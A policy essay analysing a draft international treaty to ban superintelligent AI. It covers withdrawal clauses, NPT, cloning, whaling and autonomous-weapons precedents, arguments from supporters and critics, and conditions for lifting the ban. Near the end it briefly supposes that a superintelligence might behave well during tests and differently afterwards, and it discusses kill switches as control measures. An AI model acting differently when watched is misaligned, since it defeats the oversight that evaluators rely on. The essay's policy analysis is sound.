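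Taiwan is the hardest case. Its factories make most of the leading AI processors, but China would not let it join as a state. As an outsider, Taiwan would by default be barred from buying the Dutch machines those factories need, and China could veto any exception. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement for AI like the one Taiwan already has with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, under which it follows the NPT without being a party. The draft would have to include that arrangement from the start, or China would gain a veto over Taiwan's most important industry.

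Other governments could put pressure on companies instead of states. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to pool their markets. These countries would admit only AI companies that accepted independent audits and testing before release. The plan could start without the United States or China, but it would do little about a model that a company never sold.

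### Leaving the treaty

Article X of the NPT lets a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The state must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council and explain what the events were, but nobody has the power to reject the explanation.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. After inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium, it gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended the notice one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed it had to wait only one more day. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The other parties have never settled whether it left lawfully, and nothing in Article X, the treaty's withdrawal clause, required it to give up the reactor or plutonium it had acquired as a member.

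The MIRI draft copies the "supreme interests" test but makes leaving slower and much more expensive.

| Treaty | Notice | Must the state give reasons? | What it must give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 3 months | Yes | Nothing |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Yes | Nothing |
| Nuclear test ban (not in force) | 6 months | Yes | Nothing |
| MIRI draft | 12 months | No | Large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment |

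During the notice year, the departing state would have to send this hardware abroad, to a place the Executive Council approved, or permanently disable it. Scher and colleagues say they found little precedent for such a duty. If South Korea left, it would lose its advanced chip industry as well as its data centres. Losses like these should deter a state that is only dissatisfied with the treaty, but one that had decided to build ASI would probably keep its chips and accept the consequences, which could include attack under Article XII.

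Article XV of the draft has several gaps:

- It does not prevent North Korea's manoeuvre. A state could give notice, suspend it after 364 days, and later leave with a day's warning. The article should say that a suspended notice lapses.
- The United States or China would keep its council seat while leaving, so it could veto every plan for its own chips.
- If either left, the council would have one member. The draft does not say who would then govern the treaty.

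Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty, though they concede that the sanctions did not stop North Korea. The precedent is weaker than it looks because the Security Council was using its own powers to respond to a nuclear test, not enforcing a duty that had survived withdrawal.

Some proposals mention physical barriers that would depend less on the cooperation of a country that leaves the treaty. American and Chinese officials could install switches that could permanently disable the chips in each other's data centres. New chips could require regular permission from several countries to keep running. These methods would work better than a promise, but each government would be letting its main rival shut down its AI services during an unrelated dispute.

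### Cloning: how a broad ban lost a narrow one

Drafters also affect who joins by choosing how much to ban. In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to begin work on a treaty against reproductive cloning, creating a baby who is a genetic copy of someone else. Hardly any government defended the practice. But a group that included the United States and Costa Rica also wanted to ban research cloning, in which scientists make a cloned embryo for its stem cells and never implant it. Britain, Belgium and China were among those that wanted to keep research cloning legal.

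In November 2003 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 79 to postpone discussion of a human cloning treaty. A year later governments were still deadlocked, and they agreed to work on a declaration instead. The Assembly adopted it in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Governments could disagree about whether that phrase covered research, and the declaration was not binding. Britain voted against it and continued to license cloning research.

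Besides their moral objections, supporters of the total cloning ban argued that if laboratories could legally make cloned embryos, inspectors would find it hard to stop somebody from implanting one. The MIRI draft restricts research and large training runs for a similar reason. But by insisting on the total ban, its supporters lost a treaty against reproductive cloning, which nearly everyone agreed to ban.

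Belgium had proposed a compromise in which the treaty would ban reproductive cloning and let each state make its own rules on research. This would be a poor compromise for AI because research in one country could help someone build an ASI in another, whereas a cloned embryo in a British laboratory does not endanger people in Costa Rica. AI drafters therefore have less room to narrow the ban, and a stronger reason to agree on the ASI ban first and add research controls later.

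### Autonomous weapons: the result in November 2026

The talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, show that a narrower ban may not be enough. Many treaty supporters want to ban only some of these weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, would ban unpredictable systems and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest.

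The talks on AI killer robots take place under the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Before the review conference in Geneva, seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating a rulebook, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

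The conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. It gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible.

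The dispute in Geneva was more about whether to accept binding rules at all than about which weapons to ban. Supporters could leave the consensus forum and write a treaty among themselves, as the opponents of landmines did in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, but it still reduced the use of mines elsewhere. An AI ban without the United States and China would leave out the countries where companies are most likely to build an ASI.

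### Who wants a ban

In a June 2026 article for Persuasion, an online magazine, Miotti argued that the United States should prohibit superintelligence at home and adopt a national policy of preventing it everywhere. The United States would then build an agreement whose members used export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone outside it who tried to develop superintelligence. Miotti thinks this is in every government's interest, because no state wants a system that could overpower its own security forces. In September, after the attack on Hugging Face, Miotti urged governments not to wait for another warning (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026).

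Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades. They accept that a pause of about five years might greatly reduce the danger, but say that nobody knows how long it will take to learn to control an artificial superintelligence. They would therefore prepare for a long halt, which leaders could shorten later. In 2025 they wrote that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

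On 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a debate in the British Parliament on an international moratorium (Hansard, 2026). He pointed to Mary Warnock's committee, which proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only two days. He argued that Britain could again set a standard before the technology arrived. Lord Clement-Jones cited the Montreal Protocol and said, incorrectly, that every country had signed it within two years. The protocol is still an encouraging precedent, but only 24 states signed it in September 1987, and it did not have universal membership until 2009.

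In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Des Browne, a former defence secretary, calls on Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then assemble a coalition of states to ban it globally.

Baroness Lloyd of Effra, who replied for the government in the January debate, did not commit it to a moratorium. She said existing regulators should handle most AI systems at the point of use. She pointed to the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models, and argued that Britain's security depended on being competitive in AI. Lord Clement-Jones had already objected that rules on use come too late for a system that people can no longer control. The government has since declined to support Sobel's bill.

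### Who wants to slow down instead

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on industry and government in a September 2026 essay to pace frontier AI so that it stays under human control. According to The Korea Times, his plan involves outside evaluators working inside companies, thresholds based on what models can do, and a path to shared standards. Development would continue, but more slowly when tests showed danger. The plan therefore depends on evaluators recognising a dangerous model in time, which supporters of a ban doubt anyone can do. The newspaper adds that nine of the twelve leading companies have set thresholds for extra caution but have no common benchmark.

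The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It does not think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but hopes the delay would give them time to prepare.

Trager (2026), who co-directs Oxford's AI governance initiative, sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI at present. In *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, he proposes an international standards body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering. The G7 created the task force in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It examines whether each country regulates its banks properly, rather than inspecting the banks itself, and lists the countries that don't. Banks then avoid those countries. About 200 jurisdictions have committed to the task force's standards.

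Under Trager's plan, an AI body would set safety standards and certify the countries that met them. One standard might allow AI systems to develop their successors only under strict supervision, with a way to stop the process. Members would trade AI technology only with compliant states. For instance, the Netherlands could withhold its chip-printing machines, and South Korea could withhold its memory chips, from states that don't comply. Trager thinks governments could set up the body within months.

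Such a body would be much easier to create than a treaty ban, but the comparison with banking is imperfect. Banks fear the money-laundering lists largely because they might lose access to dollars, which gives the United States great influence. In AI, the United States would be the country that most needed regulating, so smaller members would have to threaten to cut off the supplier of most of the world's AI computing. The body could also check a country's laws far more easily than it could find a secret project that broke them.

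### Washington and Beijing

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). His administration says the United States must win the AI race to stay competitive and protect national security. Miotti notes that the administration still set up voluntary reviews of AI models before release and used export controls to keep foreigners from using two of Anthropic's most capable models.

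China has put more emphasis on safety in its official documents. It recently released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which calls for AI that is safe and controllable. In *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*, Lee Kwang-hyung, a former president of the South Korean university KAIST, suggests that Beijing's concern for social stability gives it its own reason to restrain dangerous systems. But the framework only covers managing risks and doesn't commit China to stopping development. Lee thinks neither country will slow down first, partly because the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026.

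In November 2024, the United States and China agreed on one narrow rule, that decisions about nuclear weapons should not be left to AI. Since then, according to The Korea Times, talks between their economic officials have covered financial stability and misuse by criminals and other hostile groups, but not loss of control over AI.

### Critics of a ban

The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* opposes even a slowdown. It argues that nobody could check compliance in a country as large and closed as China, so a deal would slow only the United States. It compares such a deal to the Paris climate agreement, under which it says America made costly cuts while China let its emissions grow. It also objects that the people who wanted the rules would end up in charge of them, and that delay would deny patients treatments.

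Lord Markham, a Conservative, argued in the January debate that a one-sided moratorium could hand victory to North Korea or al-Qaeda. Nuclear weapons need huge, visible factories, he said, and North Korea still built them. He thinks superintelligence would need far fewer resources and be easier to hide. He would rather spend heavily on monitoring and on kill switches that Britain could share with everyone.

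Two crossbench peers, who belong to no party, were sceptical for other reasons. Lord Tarassenko said a moratorium would be unenforceable, and proposed an ethics commission and a consultation on requiring safety testing by law. Lord Patel said moratoriums do not work and that scientists need AI to learn how proteins cause disease.

The critics are right that a secret research project would be hard to find, but they overstate the difficulty of finding large training runs. Al-Qaeda could neither hide nor afford one today, though better algorithms may change that. Lord Markham's objection to a one-sided moratorium doesn't answer Lord Hunt, who had asked for an international one. The MIRI draft's exception for narrow applications would protect much medical AI work, but the draft would still delay any treatment that only a more capable general model could find.

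Moral Weights' *The Selfish Moratorium* quotes a critic at the American Enterprise Institute who wrote that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The essay replies that self-interest could lead countries to stop. To see how, suppose that winning the race is worth 100 points to a government, that losing it costs 100, and that building superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, whoever builds it.

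If the rival is racing, stopping does not remove the danger, so the government should race too. If the rival has stopped, whether the government should race depends on how bad it thinks extinction would be. Racing offers a 90 per cent chance of gaining 100 points, worth 90 on average, and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. Racing is a bad bet if extinction counts as a loss of more than 900 points, or nine times the loss from losing the race. Most people would surely consider extinction far worse than that.

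On these assumptions, each side wants to stop if it can be sure the other has. The critics' case then rests mainly on doubts about verification, or on the belief that the risk of extinction is tiny. If the risk were one in a million, extinction would have to be about a million times as bad as losing before stopping made sense. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about the probability of extinction, which nobody knows how to measure.

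### Conditions for lifting the ban

The 2025 statement on superintelligence would keep the prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Scher and colleagues suggest more detailed conditions:

- researchers have a record, over several years, of solving problems in making AI do what people intend
- experts agree that the methods would work on an ASI
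- strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems
- a cautious development project is in place under global monitoring

According to the discussion that accompanies the draft, leaders may also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power before lifting the ban. But these conditions appear only in that discussion. The articles contain no test for ending the ban, which has unlimited duration. The United States and China can amend any article by agreeing with each other, so they could lift the ban at any time without meeting any of the conditions.

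The halt to commercial whaling shows that a ban can be hard to end even when it includes a plan for review. When the International Whaling Commission adopted the halt in 1982, it promised to reassess whale stocks by 1990 and consider new catch limits. Its scientists then developed a cautious method for setting quotas, which the commission accepted in 1994 but has never used to allow commercial hunting. Members could not agree on how to supervise whalers, and some opposed whaling regardless of how many whales there were. Lifting the halt requires three-quarters of the votes. Japan eventually left the commission. If an AI treaty set conditions for ending its ban without saying who decides whether they are met, a state that believed it had met them might also leave.

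A scientific panel could judge whether the technical conditions have been met. The UN already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which warned in September 2026 that current safeguards were "unravelling". That panel has no power to certify anything, but states could give the power to a similar body. Its members should have no financial interest in the decision, which would exclude many of the people who understand the systems best. The treaty would also have to say how many members must agree, because "consensus" could mean a bare majority or everyone.

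Even an honest panel would have incomplete evidence. Researchers could show that their methods had worked for years on weaker systems, but a superintelligence might behave well during tests and differently afterwards. If AI systems had done much of the safety research, the panel might also need other AI systems to check it.

Public support is harder still to certify. Poll results can change within months, and a poll in China would not reliably show what people think. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of governments and AI companies. Its members could hear evidence before deciding, unlike most people who answer a poll. But governments would have to let their citizens take part freely and promise in advance to accept a refusal by the assembly.

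A workable clause could require approval from the panel, then the assembly, and then a vote of the parties in which the United States and China each kept a veto. It should also lift the ban in steps. The parties could first allow the monitored project to train one model slightly above the cap, and require a new finding from the panel before the next. If the panel were wrong about a small step, people might still have time to stop, which they would not if the parties lifted the whole ban at once and the first system built was an ASI.
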